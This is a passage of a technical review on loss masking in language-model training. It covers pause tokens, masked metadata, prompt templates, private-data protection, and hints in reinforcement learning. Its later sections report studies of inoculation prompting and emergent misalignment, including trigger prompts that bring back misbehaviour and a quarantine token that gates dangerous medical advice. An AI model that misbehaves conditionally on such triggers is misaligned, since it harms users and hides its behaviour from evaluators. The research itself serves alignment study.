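Zero out of 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the count included only exact copies of the whole signature, so a text with just the phone number right would not have counted. Even so, the mask has a very large effect, because a ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and in this data the model could learn the correct one only from the loss on the digits themselves. A model can learn a toxic word, by contrast, from many other texts.

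Kosireddy and Lucas's experiment with email signatures provides almost no evidence about how masked text serves as context. In the example they print, the signature ends the email, so no scored token comes after it. Masking the signature there has nearly the same effect on training as deleting it, as with padding after an answer. In their other experiment, on hidden trigger phrases, they found that a model can respond to a masked phrase in its input without producing that phrase unprompted. They left probing the masked models for internal traces of the protected text to future work.

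Real private data is harder to protect because nobody has marked where it is. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tried to find it automatically. Their method runs the training data through a second model that was not trained on the private text, then masks short stretches to which that model assigns very low probability. Any model that has not memorised a random account number will assign it a low probability, while most ordinary code is easier to predict.

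They tested the method by fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on programming chats that contained 100 invented private values, such as usernames and recovery codes. Each value appeared in 100 chats. An attacker then received about the first three quarters of a value and had 128 attempts to complete it. Without a mask, the attack recovered 66.3% of the values exactly or approximately. With the strongest version of the mask, it recovered 2.3%. Masking the same number of tokens at random gave recovery rates between 66% and 80%, so the protection depended on which tokens were masked.

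The same approach worked on habits. Tyagi and colleagues gave invented users harmless coding quirks, such as unnecessary parentheses, and trained a model on those users' code. The quirks appeared in 23.6% of test tasks without the mask and 1.3% with it. Masking exactly the tokens that made up the quirks resulted in a rate of about 1%.

These results describe only what the models wrote. Tyagi and colleagues warn that masking does not formally guarantee privacy, because a model can still learn about a masked value from its context or from other copies. If a masked account number appears again in a later, unmasked line, the model is trained to write it there. Their method therefore also masks repeated copies, but it cannot as easily catch an unmasked sentence that describes a private fact in different words.

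### Reciting a text and responding to it

Recitation tests measure $p_\theta(s\mid x)$, the probability that the model writes the passage $s$. The model responds to the passage if $s$ changes the probability of the text $y$ that comes next, so that $p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$ differs from $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The probability of writing the passage and the passage's effect on later text depend on the same weights, but one can't be inferred from the other.

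Two hypothetical models could each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain passage but differ in how they use it. The first gives a particular answer 90% of the time when the passage is in its input and 10% of the time when it is not. The second gives that answer 10% of the time in both cases. In 100 samples, each model has about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the passage, so testing whether they recite it will almost certainly give the same result for both. Testing them with the passage in the input is the only way to tell them apart.

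A model can retain traces of a memorised text even after developers train it to stop reciting that text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) cites studies in which probes recovered such traces from inside the model. A loss mask instead prevents the model from learning to recite the text in the first place. Traces are still likely, because the losses on later tokens train the network to keep information about masked tokens that helps predict those later tokens.

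A model's failure to recite a text is therefore no evidence that the model does not respond to it. Testing for a response requires putting the text, or something close to it, in the input, and an outside tester may not have either. Sampling the model's output is unlikely to reveal the text if training masked it well.

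## What happens when the masked text is taken away

Deleting a scaffold to measure the dependence gap also shortens the input and changes its layout, and a model can do badly just because it never saw that layout in training. One way to separate this effect from the loss of the scaffold's content is to replace the scaffold with different text of the same form. If the model does as well as before, it needed only the familiar format, but if it does worse, the content mattered too.

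### Pause tokens

Pause tokens are a useful first case because they have no content for the model to rely on. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added copies of a single meaningless token to a model's input. Each copy adds a column of computation whose results the model can use when it answers.

They pretrained a model of about one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with pauses at 10% of the positions, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. In both stages the loss excluded every prediction of a pause. Other models had pauses in only one stage, or in neither. Models fine-tuned with pauses also had them at test time. The table gives scores on four of the tasks, using the better of the two pause counts.

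| Task | No pauses | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |

Goyal and colleagues also varied the number of pauses at test time. A model trained with pauses in both stages, with ten in fine-tuning, still beat the no-pause baseline when tested with only five. Its performance collapsed with none, although the paper's first version notes that it behaved reasonably with as few as two. The paper plots this collapse without listing the scores, but it reports that every pause-trained model did worse without pauses than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. If that includes SQuAD, the dependence gap there is more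 than 19 points.

The change of format is a better explanation for the collapse than lost computation, which probably isn't the cause because two pauses provide only a fifth of the extra columns that the model had in training. During fine-tuning, the model always predicted the first word of the answer from the position of the last pause. Without pauses, it has to make that prediction from the last word of the question. Fine-tuning never taught it to do this, because that word always came just before a pause and the mask excluded the prediction there from the loss. In these experiments, unlike in an ordinary chat model, the question's tokens could also attend to the pauses after them, so removing the pauses changed how the model processed the question.

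Models that had pauses only in fine-tuning were less affected by changes in the number of pauses, which is consistent with how little they had gained from them. Models that had pauses only in pretraining did about as well without them as models that never had any, except on LAMBADA, where their scores varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning without pauses seems to have removed any reliance on them that pretraining had created.

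Goyal and colleagues also gave an ordinary model 10 or 50 full stops before its answer and saw no improvement, so extra token positions help only a model that has learned to use them. Giving full stops instead of pause tokens to a model trained with pauses would be the reverse test, and would show whether the model needs the pause token itself or only a delay.

Later work used pauses to improve training rather than to give the model time to think. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, put masked pauses at the ends of reasoning steps in the training answers. This raised the average maths score of each of the six models tested by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. When they put the pauses between question and answer instead, as Goyal and colleagues had, one model's maths score fell slightly and its coding score rose slightly.

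The loss never rewards writing a pause, so the answers these models write should contain none. Kim and colleagues say the effects of training are present even when pauses are absent at inference. One possible reason is that the benefit is stored at ordinary tokens. They trained a linear probe to predict the numerical answer to each reasoning step from the model's activations at the full stop just before the pause. The probe was right 28% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning without pauses. The model no longer had to predict the first word of the next step at the full stop, which may have left more room there for information that later positions could use. But the main results do not compare the same model with and without pauses, so they don't establish the size of its dependence gap.

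One of the paper's smaller experiments could be an example of dependence. A small transformer learned one set of number sequences and then a second. Some copies saw a masked pause after every number in the second set. All the copies learned the second set equally well, but loss on the first set rose to about 6 in the copies trained without pauses and only about 1.5 in those trained with them. Kim and colleagues interpret this as better retention of earlier learning. The model may also have learned to associate the second set with the pauses and gone back to its earlier behaviour when there were none. The paper's theoretical argument fits this reading, because it predicts better retention when pauses make the model represent the new inputs more differently from the old ones. Testing the second set without pauses would help settle the question.

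### Web domains before documents

A web domain, unlike a pause, can contain information about the text that follows. Gao and colleagues masked the domains and trained four versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens each. They tested all four without domains and averaged the results over ten benchmarks.

| Where the domains appeared in training | Average score without domains |
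|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.7 |
| Before every document | 50.3 |
| Before 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Before every document in the first 90% of training, then nowhere | 56.7 |

Always training with domains lowered the model's score by 5.4 points when it was tested without them. Ending training with a domain-free phase more than made up for this, leaving the model a point above one that had never seen a domain. Extending that phase to 20% of training gave a score of 56.8, and extending it to 30% gave 56.2. Each figure comes from one run, but when Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the standard run on different data, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

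The 5.4 points measure how far the second model fell short of ordinary training. They are not a dependence gap, because the paper gives no score for that model with its domains restored. The losses were very uneven. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2 and the harder of two science tests from 42.7 to 28.8, which together account for about three-quarters of the net loss. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 41.0. This unevenness is weak evidence that the missing first line did not simply confuse the model, since confusion would probably have lowered its scores more evenly.

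Comparing two domains is a better way to test whether the content of the address matters. Gao and colleagues took the model whose training had ended with a phase that left out domains, and gave it questions without worked examples. Before each question they put the address of either 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Test | No domain | 4chan | Fact Monster |
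|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

Both addresses restore the training format, but one lowered every score and the other raised every score. The model was therefore responding to the specific site named, and the choice of site made a difference of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. However, this model had already learned to work without domains, so the same comparison would be more informative for the model that always had them in training.

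The word "unknown" could serve as a neutral tag in such a test. In one variant, Gao and colleagues kept only the most common domains and replaced the rest with "unknown". If they skipped the domain-free phase and put "unknown" before each test question, each prompt would have the familiar format but give almost no information about the source, so any recovery would be due to the format.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* offers an explanation from experiments in which the metadata described the artificial grammar behind each text. Without the metadata, a model has to infer the grammar from the text itself. Models trained with metadata were worse at this than models trained without it when the prompt was short, but did about as well when it was longer. This may be why their average loss without metadata looked normal despite this weakness with short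 prompts.

A change of format explains this pattern less well, because the metadata is missing from long prompts too. But a longer prompt also puts more familiar text between the unusual opening and the answer, so format could still play a part. It is also unclear how well the result applies to real web text. In Gao and colleagues' study, the model that always had domains in training did badly without domains on a ten-benchmark average, even though the prompts included five worked examples.

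### Switching prompt templates

A prompt template is the fixed text that a developer puts around every user's question. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained chat models with one template and tested them with another. They don't say in the main text whether the loss excluded the template, so the results are evidence about removing a training prompt that may not have been masked. Masking may make little difference for a fixed template, since a model soon learns to predict text that never changes.

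In one set of experiments, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K. They trained one version with the safety prompt that Meta recommends for the model, which asks it to be helpful, respectful and honest. They trained another with the generic wording that developers use with Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples. They then tested the models with these templates and with only the markers of the chat format. The figures are percentages of maths problems solved, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

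| Model | With the template | With bare chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, safety prompt | 6.5 | 20.3 |
| Trained with the safety prompt | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Original, Alpaca wording | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Trained with the Alpaca wording | 33.1 | 15.6 |

Without the Alpaca wording, the trained model scored 17.5 points lower and did worse than before fine-tuning. The wording is the same for every problem, so removing it takes away no information about the problem. The drop must have another cause, such as the unfamiliar format.

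With the safety prompt, the gap was only 1.9 points after training. Before training, the prompt had lowered the score by 13.8 points, so the gap changed almost as much as it did with the Alpaca wording. But the outcome for users was very different, because the model trained with the safety prompt kept most of its improvement without it.

Lyu and colleagues also gave the models 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. The next table shows how often replies received the worst rating before and after fine-tuning on maths with the safety prompt.

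| Model | Safety prompt present | Safety prompt absent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, original | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat, trained with the prompt | 18.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained with the prompt | 27.0% | 36.3% |

After training, Llama gave harmful replies more often with the safety prompt than without it. The maths data contained no harmful requests, but every example included the safety prompt followed by an answer to the question, so Llama may have learned to treat the prompt as a cue to answer. In GPT-3.5 the prompt still gave some protection, though its effect shrank from 26.5 points to about 9. In a single run on a broader set of instructions, Llama again gave more harmful replies with the prompt (21.5%) than without it (18.5%).

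Lyu and colleagues recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one at test time. With this method, Llama gave harmful replies to 1.1% of the requests and solved 30.0% of the maths problems. The prompt seems to keep its original effect when training has not paired it with something else.

The damage extended to other safety prompts. Self-Reminder, for example, places reminders both before and after the user's question. With Self-Reminder at test time, the rate of harmful replies was 6.9% for the model trained with Meta's safety prompt and 0.2% for the model trained with bare chat markers. So the first model's behaviour did not depend on the exact wording of Meta's prompt. The model may have responded to the meaning the two prompts share, or just to extra instructions around the question. Training with an unrelated prompt of the same length would help tell which.

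### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting deliberately creates the dependence that was a side effect in the experiments so far. It ties the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, so the behaviour should disappear when the prompt is removed. As with templates, the evidence is about removing a training prompt, whether or not the loss excluded it.

Inoculation can work well by this standard. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a critical study of inoculation and similar methods, cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment when developers used inoculation in production reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models. The 75–90% figure doesn't measure a dependence gap, which would require a test with the prompt restored.

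Some of the reduction may be unrelated to what the prompt asks for. Riché and Warncke control for this with irrelevant sentences, such as the remark about Venus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted trait appears in 60% of answers after ordinary training, 10% after training with an inoculation prompt that is then removed, and 40% after doing the same with an irrelevant sentence. Then 20 of the 50 points could come from removing any fixed text, and only the other 30 from the request itself. In most of Riché and Warncke's setups, traits weakened when the irrelevant sentence was removed after training, so a study without such a control may overstate how much the request contributes.

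Tan and colleagues tested how easily an inoculated behaviour comes back. They trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt, or with one that called it helpful, honest and harmless. Adding "You are evil" or "You are malicious" readily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree.

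The harmless prompt partly controls for format. It restores a system prompt of the usual kind, and the misaligned behaviour does not return, so having a system prompt is not enough to trigger it. But this prompt also includes an instruction to behave well, which could suppress misalignment that a neutral prompt would allow. A factual sentence on an unrelated subject would be a better control.

The result with "You write secure code" suggests that the model was not simply following instructions, since the prompt concerns the same subject as the training data but calls for the opposite behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* reports a similar pattern in a model that had learned a Hitler persona in training. The original inoculation prompt brought the persona back, and so did "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Some seemingly unrelated prompts that shared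 only a few words with the original also brought it back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, negating the inoculation prompt also often failed to prevent bad behaviour.

These triggers are hard to classify as either content or format. A prompt with the opposite meaning still has the same topic as the original, but a few shared words might also be enough to produce a similar internal state. That would fit *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, which found a link between internal state and the return of a behaviour. A more direct test would compare paraphrases that share no words with the original prompt against unrelated sentences that reuse its words.

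A prompt such as "You are evil" might also make a model misbehave without any training on bad data, so these tests need a baseline from before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) measured this baseline for its inoculation prompts. In its experiments on emergent misalignment, the prompts often produced neither the narrow bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, nor general misalignment. The paper suggests the original model may have been refusing harmful requests. The researchers then tried ten rewordings and chose the most effective, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". If a prompt has little effect before fine-tuning but reliably produces the behaviour afterwards, training must have created most of that response.

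## Whether scoring the scaffold as well would reduce the dependence

The experiments on removing a scaffold show that a model can come to depend on text that training always supplied. They don't compare a masked scaffold with a scored one, so they don't show whether the loss mask increases this dependence. If it does, a trainer could reduce the dependence by turning the mask off.

### What scoring the scaffold changes

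Suppose the loss counts the scaffold's tokens with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\ell_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{scaffold}}$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ masks the scaffold's loss, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary training. The loss term for the answer is the same in both cases, so a model flexible enough to do well on both the scaffold and the answer can give equally good answers at either setting. Neither setting determines how the model behaves without the scaffold.

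Any difference must come from the gradient of the second term, which changes weights that the answer also uses. This indirect influence can be large. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* includes some models trained only to predict prompts, with zero loss weight on responses. After training on the largest of three datasets, these models still did notably better than the untuned models on four of five benchmarks.

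The extra gradient from scoring the scaffold could increase or reduce the dependence. Learning to predict the scaffold could sharpen the network's representation of it, or could fill that representation with features that help predict the next word but not the answer. In the two-weight example, where the desired output is 4, gradient descent from zero leaves an output of $4/(1+s^2)$ when the scaffold is absent, where $s$ is the strength of the scaffold feature. At $s=1$, that output is 2. If scoring the scaffold strengthened the feature to 1.5, the output would drop to about 1.2, and if scoring weakened it to 0.5, the output would rise to 3.2.

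The scaffold's position matters too. If a hint comes after the question, scoring it trains the model to produce the hint from the question. When the hint is missing at test time, the model might write a similar one, or might already carry some of the hint's content in the vectors at the question's positions. Either would narrow the gap between its answers with and without the hint.

A system prompt comes before the question, so learning to predict it teaches the model nothing about how to answer. If the prompt is the same in every example, the gradient from scoring it soon becomes small. Once the model gives each prompt token a probability of 0.999, the gradient on the correct token's logit is only −0.001.

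### A token that the model read but did not learn to write

An appendix to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* contains a more direct test. The paper's method is a variant of inoculation prompting that uses a new token, called the quarantine token, which the researchers added to the model's vocabulary so that it had no earlier meaning. They taught the model what the token meant before using it.

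The training started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, and had three stages. The first was midtraining, which comes between pretraining and chat training.

| Stage | Training text | Where the quarantine token appears | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 300 million tokens of invented documents and 300 million of earlier pretraining text | in the invented documents | everything except the quarantine token |
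| Chat training | 200,000 ordinary conversations | nowhere | the assistant's replies |
| Risky-advice training | 18,447 conversations with dangerous medical, financial or sports advice | in the system prompt | the assistant's replies |

The invented documents described AI systems that behaved badly in quarantine mode and well outside it. In one, an assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to take ibuprofen and wait, and a note adds that in normal operation it would recommend emergency care. The documents were meant to lead the model to later connect the risky advice with quarantine mode and give such advice only in that mode.

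The researchers then tested the model with the prompt "You are an AI assistant." They compared the model with a baseline whose risky-advice training used the same system prompts, but which was never trained on the invented documents, so the token's name was a string of ordinary tokens to it.

| Model | Rate of risky advice | Rate of broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| With inoculation midtraining | 0.21 | 0.17 |

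The second column averages six tests, including forbidden requests and questions about the model's goals. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

Putting the quarantine token back in the prompt raised the midtrained model's misalignment to roughly the baseline's level under the same prompt. The midtrained model had therefore learned to give the bad advice, but whether it gave it depended heavily on the token.

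Part of this dependence arose even without documents about bad behaviour. The researchers also trained models on documents in which quarantine mode made an AI relate everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. On average, these models gave risky advice 9 percentage points less often than the baseline and scored 13 points lower on broader misalignment. One possible reason is the effect that *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found with irrelevant sentences. The risky-advice stage used 64 system prompts, and the quarantine token was the main thing they had in common.

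To test the mask, the researchers trained a second version of the model with the same data, vocabulary and training settings, but scored the quarantine token. With the plain prompt, the masked model was "markedly safer" than the scored one. It also kept slightly more of its general ability. The two versions had behaved equally well before the risky-advice training.

The inference that masking widened the dependence gap is natural, but it assumes that the scored model gave as much bad advice as the masked one when the token was present. The paper's written conclusion about safety compares the models only under the plain prompt, and the gap also depends on their rates of bad advice with the token. The researchers describe the mechanism as poorly understood.

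The results on writing style are evidence against the alternative explanation that the masked model simply learned less from the risky-advice data. When the bad advice was written in German, in capitals or in verse, the masked and scored models carried these styles over to other questions to a similar degree. A model that had learned less overall would probably have carried over less of the style too.

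### What else could explain the difference

The two versions differed only in midtraining. During the risky-advice stage, the token was in a system prompt that was unscored in both versions. The experiment therefore tests whether learning to read a token without predicting it makes a model depend on the token more in later training. It does not test the effect of scoring a scaffold while the model is learning to use it.

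Scoring the token in midtraining could have spread quarantine mode into ordinary conversations. It trained the model to predict the token from the text before it, and the documents were full of AI assistants answering users. The scored model may therefore have learned to predict the token whenever it acted as an assistant, which may have put it into an internal state close to the one the token produces. Its behaviour without the token would then be more like its behaviour with it. Masking would prevent this because it removes the training to predict the token.

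A simpler possibility is that the scored model sometimes wrote the token in its own reply and then read it. The masked models could not write the token, but in reinforcement learning they sometimes invented substitutes. One told a user asking about a seizure that it was giving advice in "elcome mode". If the scored model could write the real token, some of its replies to the plain prompt may have included it, and those replies would not show how the model behaves without the token. Counting the replies that contain the token would test this.

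Both explanations imply that scoring the scaffold narrows the gap, but they also show why the result might not apply to other scaffolds. Learning to produce a missing quarantine token is harmful because the token is a signal to misbehave, whereas learning to produce a missing hint would be useful because the model could then partly help itself.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to dependence, is that scoring the newly added token disrupted the model more. A model has no prior training on a new token, so it probably gives the token a low probability at first, and each appearance produces a large loss. The resulting gradients change shared weights, which would fit the slightly lower general ability of the model trained with the token scored. Scoring an ordinary system prompt should be less disruptive, because the model has already been trained on its words.

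Chance could also account for some of the difference. The researchers averaged each model's results over five versions of the risky-advice data, but all five started from the same midtrained model. When they repeated midtraining with the same amount of newly drawn data, the rate for risky advice was 0.26, compared with 0.21 originally, and the rate for broader misalignment was 0.19, compared with 0.17. In reinforcement learning, the repeated model confined bad behaviour much less well than the original, and the researchers concluded that success was partly luck. Several pairs of midtraining runs, with the scaffold masked in one run of each pair and scored in the other, would show how much of the difference comes from the mask.

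Even in the masked model, the bad advice depended on more than the token. The researchers tested prompts of the form "You are an AI assistant in X mode", replacing X with an ordinary English word.

| Prompt | Rate of risky advice | Rate of broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

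Before the risky-advice stage, all four prompts had given rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the words did not cause the behaviour by themselves. The ordinary word "quarantine" was almost as effective as leaving out the midtraining, although the researchers had kept that word out of the invented documents. Masking the token may have made the model safer under a plain prompt, but it did not make the behaviour depend on the token alone.

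The method also did not work reliably in other models in the same family. It had no consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on risky advice. The researchers tested the mask in the 120-billion-parameter model, for which they had tuned their settings, so the value of masking might also depend on those settings.

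### Giving prompts some weight in the loss

Researchers have more often studied whether scoring prompts improves a model's answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers choose a weight for the loss on prompt tokens, with a default of 0.01, until the company removed the option in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on two seven-billion-parameter Llama models. When the training answers were much shorter than the prompts, moderate weights worked best overall, with a predicted optimum of about 0.24. When the answers were longer than the prompts, they found no significant effect.

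Shi and colleagues scored prompts and responses equally, a method they called Instruction Modelling. According to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, this helped only when long prompts came with short responses or when there were few training examples.

That paper then varied the prompt weight and the response weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 usable settings, and trained five models on three datasets with each setting. The best setting for each model and dataset beat the usual masked loss by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. The gain was above 10% for six of the fifteen pairs of model and dataset, and below 5% for the rest.

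This average probably overstates the benefit of scoring prompts, because it compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting and uses the same benchmarks to pick the best setting and measure its lead. The usual loss never had the best average performance of the 35, a result the paper stresses, but even if all the settings were equally good, any given one would have about a 65% chance of never coming first in fifteen comparisons.

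The best prompt weight was zero in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. In those cases, changing the response weight only multiplies the usual masked loss by a constant, so any improvement must come from something other than scoring the prompt, such as smaller training steps or random variation.

The paper also measured robustness by scoring how much misspelling, rewording or reformatting 5,000 prompts changed each model's responses. The usual masked loss gave the least sensitive model in only one of the fifteen combinations, and sometimes left a model more sensitive than it had been before fine-tuning. But the clearest pattern was that lower *response* weights reduced sensitivity. A model trained with a low response weight may just have changed less during fine-tuning.

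Masking measurably affected how well models predicted prompts. After the usual training, models gave the prompts in their training data lower probabilities than the untuned models had, even though the loss excluded those prompts. The best weighted loss raised these probabilities in the Llama and Gemma models. The researchers suggest that lower prompt probabilities may hurt a model's understanding of instructions, but the results with masked author names showed that a model can use text it is unlikely to write.

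Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 30,000 invented maths problems in nine African languages, with the prompts either scored or masked, and tested it on 250 problems in each of seven languages. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

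| Test language | Prompts scored | Prompts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Hausa | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Swahili | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| Zulu | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| English | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| French | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Average | 39.4 | 38.7 |

The difference in the average is 12 correct answers out of 1,750, and masking did better in four of the seven languages. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 with scored prompts and 29.7 with masked ones. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that the extra loss may help a model understand languages it has rarely seen. If so, the benefit comes from more practice with the language and has little to do with whether a model depends on a scaffold.

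None of these comparisons measures a dependence gap. Their prompts include the question itself, so removing the prompt would leave the model with nothing to answer. Rewording the prompt doesn't test what happens when it is removed, because the reworded version still contains the same request. A model could handle every rewording of a hint and still fail without the hint.

### Crossing the mask with removal

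To find out whether the mask increases dependence, one would train two models on the same examples, one with the scaffold masked and one with it scored, and test each with and without the scaffold. The effect of the mask is the difference between their dependence gaps:

$$(\text{masked, present}-\text{masked, absent})-(\text{scored, present}-\text{scored, absent})$$

Three sets of invented scores show why the experiment needs all four measurements.

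| Possible result | Masked, present | Masked, absent | Scored, present | Scored, absent | Extra gap due to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring helps only when the scaffold is absent | 80 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Scoring helps equally in both cases | 80 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Scoring hurts only when the scaffold is present | 80 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

The first two results look the same if one tests the model only without the scaffold, but the mask increases dependence only in the first. In the third, scoring the scaffold narrows the gap between performance with and without it, but the model does no better without the scaffold, so a trainer would gain nothing from scoring it.

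Each answer token would have to carry the same weight in the loss for both models. Many trainers divide the total loss by the number of scored tokens, so scoring the scaffold as well lowers each answer token's weight. With an 80-token scaffold and a 20-token answer, that weight would fall from 1/20 to 1/100. Summing the token losses without dividing, as Ogundepo and colleagues did, keeps the weight the same.

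The experiment would also need several training runs for each model, because a difference between two gaps is noisier than any single score. With 1,000 independent test questions for each of the four measurements and scores like those in the table, the sampling error in that difference would be about 3 points, and variation between training runs would add to it.

Repeating the experiment with different scaffolds could help explain the result. If scoring narrowed the gap for hints that follow the question but not for a fixed system prompt, the model would probably have learned to produce the hints itself. Preventing it from writing any part of the hint at test time would show whether it needed to write the hint out. If scoring narrowed the gap for a fixed prompt too, the cause would more likely be a change in how the network represents the prompt.

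## Hints and retrieved text in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, so it needs no written answer to copy. When a problem is too hard, trainers often add a hint during training and leave it out when they test the model. The loss usually excludes the hint, but the model still learns from answers it wrote with the hint in its context. Training with hints could therefore produce a model that needs them, and some experiments show signs of this. In other experiments, training with hints that were excluded from the loss greatly improved the model's performance when no hints were given.

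### The policy gradient with a hint

For each question, the model samples several answers, and a program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that question. If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The policy gradient, scaled by the advantage, makes an answer's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

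Write $x$ for the question, $h$ for the hint, $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of answer $i$, and $A_i$ for that answer's advantage. The model's probability is conventionally called its policy, $\pi_\theta$. Up to scaling, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,h,y_{i,<t})$$

With an advantage of 1, this is the ordinary gradient step on the answer's cross-entropy loss, with the hint masked. The sum has no terms for predicting the hint, but every term is conditioned on $h$. The update therefore trains the model to answer when the hint is present, and its gradient reaches the hint through attention, as in supervised training. A negative advantage reverses the gradient, so if attending to the hint made a wrong answer more likely, the update reduces that attention.

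A trainer could also remove the hint from the condition by sampling an answer with the hint and then computing the answer's log-probability without it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because the update would no longer match the process that produced the answer. It describes training as markedly less stable under this mismatch when correct answers are rare. The paper's method keeps the hint in the condition, so any improvement in answering without hints has to come indirectly.

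### When every attempt fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, computes the baseline from the group of answers to the same question. If they all fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. With $G$ answers and a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

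| Success rate | Chance of a useful group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

A hint helps by moving a question out of the first row, but a hint that gives away the answer moves the question into the last row.

Hard questions make up much of the available training data. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a common maths training set, and the model produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems.

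In self-hinting, a method from Liao and colleagues, the model writes its own hints during training. It turns a reference solution into a short plan at one of several levels of detail. Each time a question comes up, the model first tries it without a hint. If every attempt fails, it tries again with the least detailed plan, then with more detailed ones, until an attempt succeeds or it has tried the most detailed plan. The model therefore stops getting hints for a question once it begins to solve it alone.

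A version that uses less compute sets each question's hint level once per pass through the data. It raises the level if the success rate on the previous pass was too low and never lowers it, so a question that has needed a hint keeps one in every later pass. The full version performed better. Liao and colleagues attribute this to faster recovery when training stalls, but the full version also gives the model more practice without hints, which may have helped.

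Across six benchmarks, self-hinting beat GRPO by an average of 1.2 to 2.0 points on three models, all tested without hints. The researchers also trained a model on 4,500 problems that had never yielded a correct answer in an earlier run. When trained without hints, the model eventually became less accurate as it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. With self-hinting, its accuracy rose steadily. These comparisons show that training with hints helped, but they don't measure a dependence gap, which would also require testing the trained models with hints.

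### When the hint opens the answer

An *action* is something the policy chose to write, so a hint in the prompt is never an action. Trainers can instead begin the answer with part of a known solution and let the model finish it. The software may then mask that opening from the loss or score it as though the model had written it. If masked, the opening is context like any other hint, except that it comes after the markers that separate prompt from answer.

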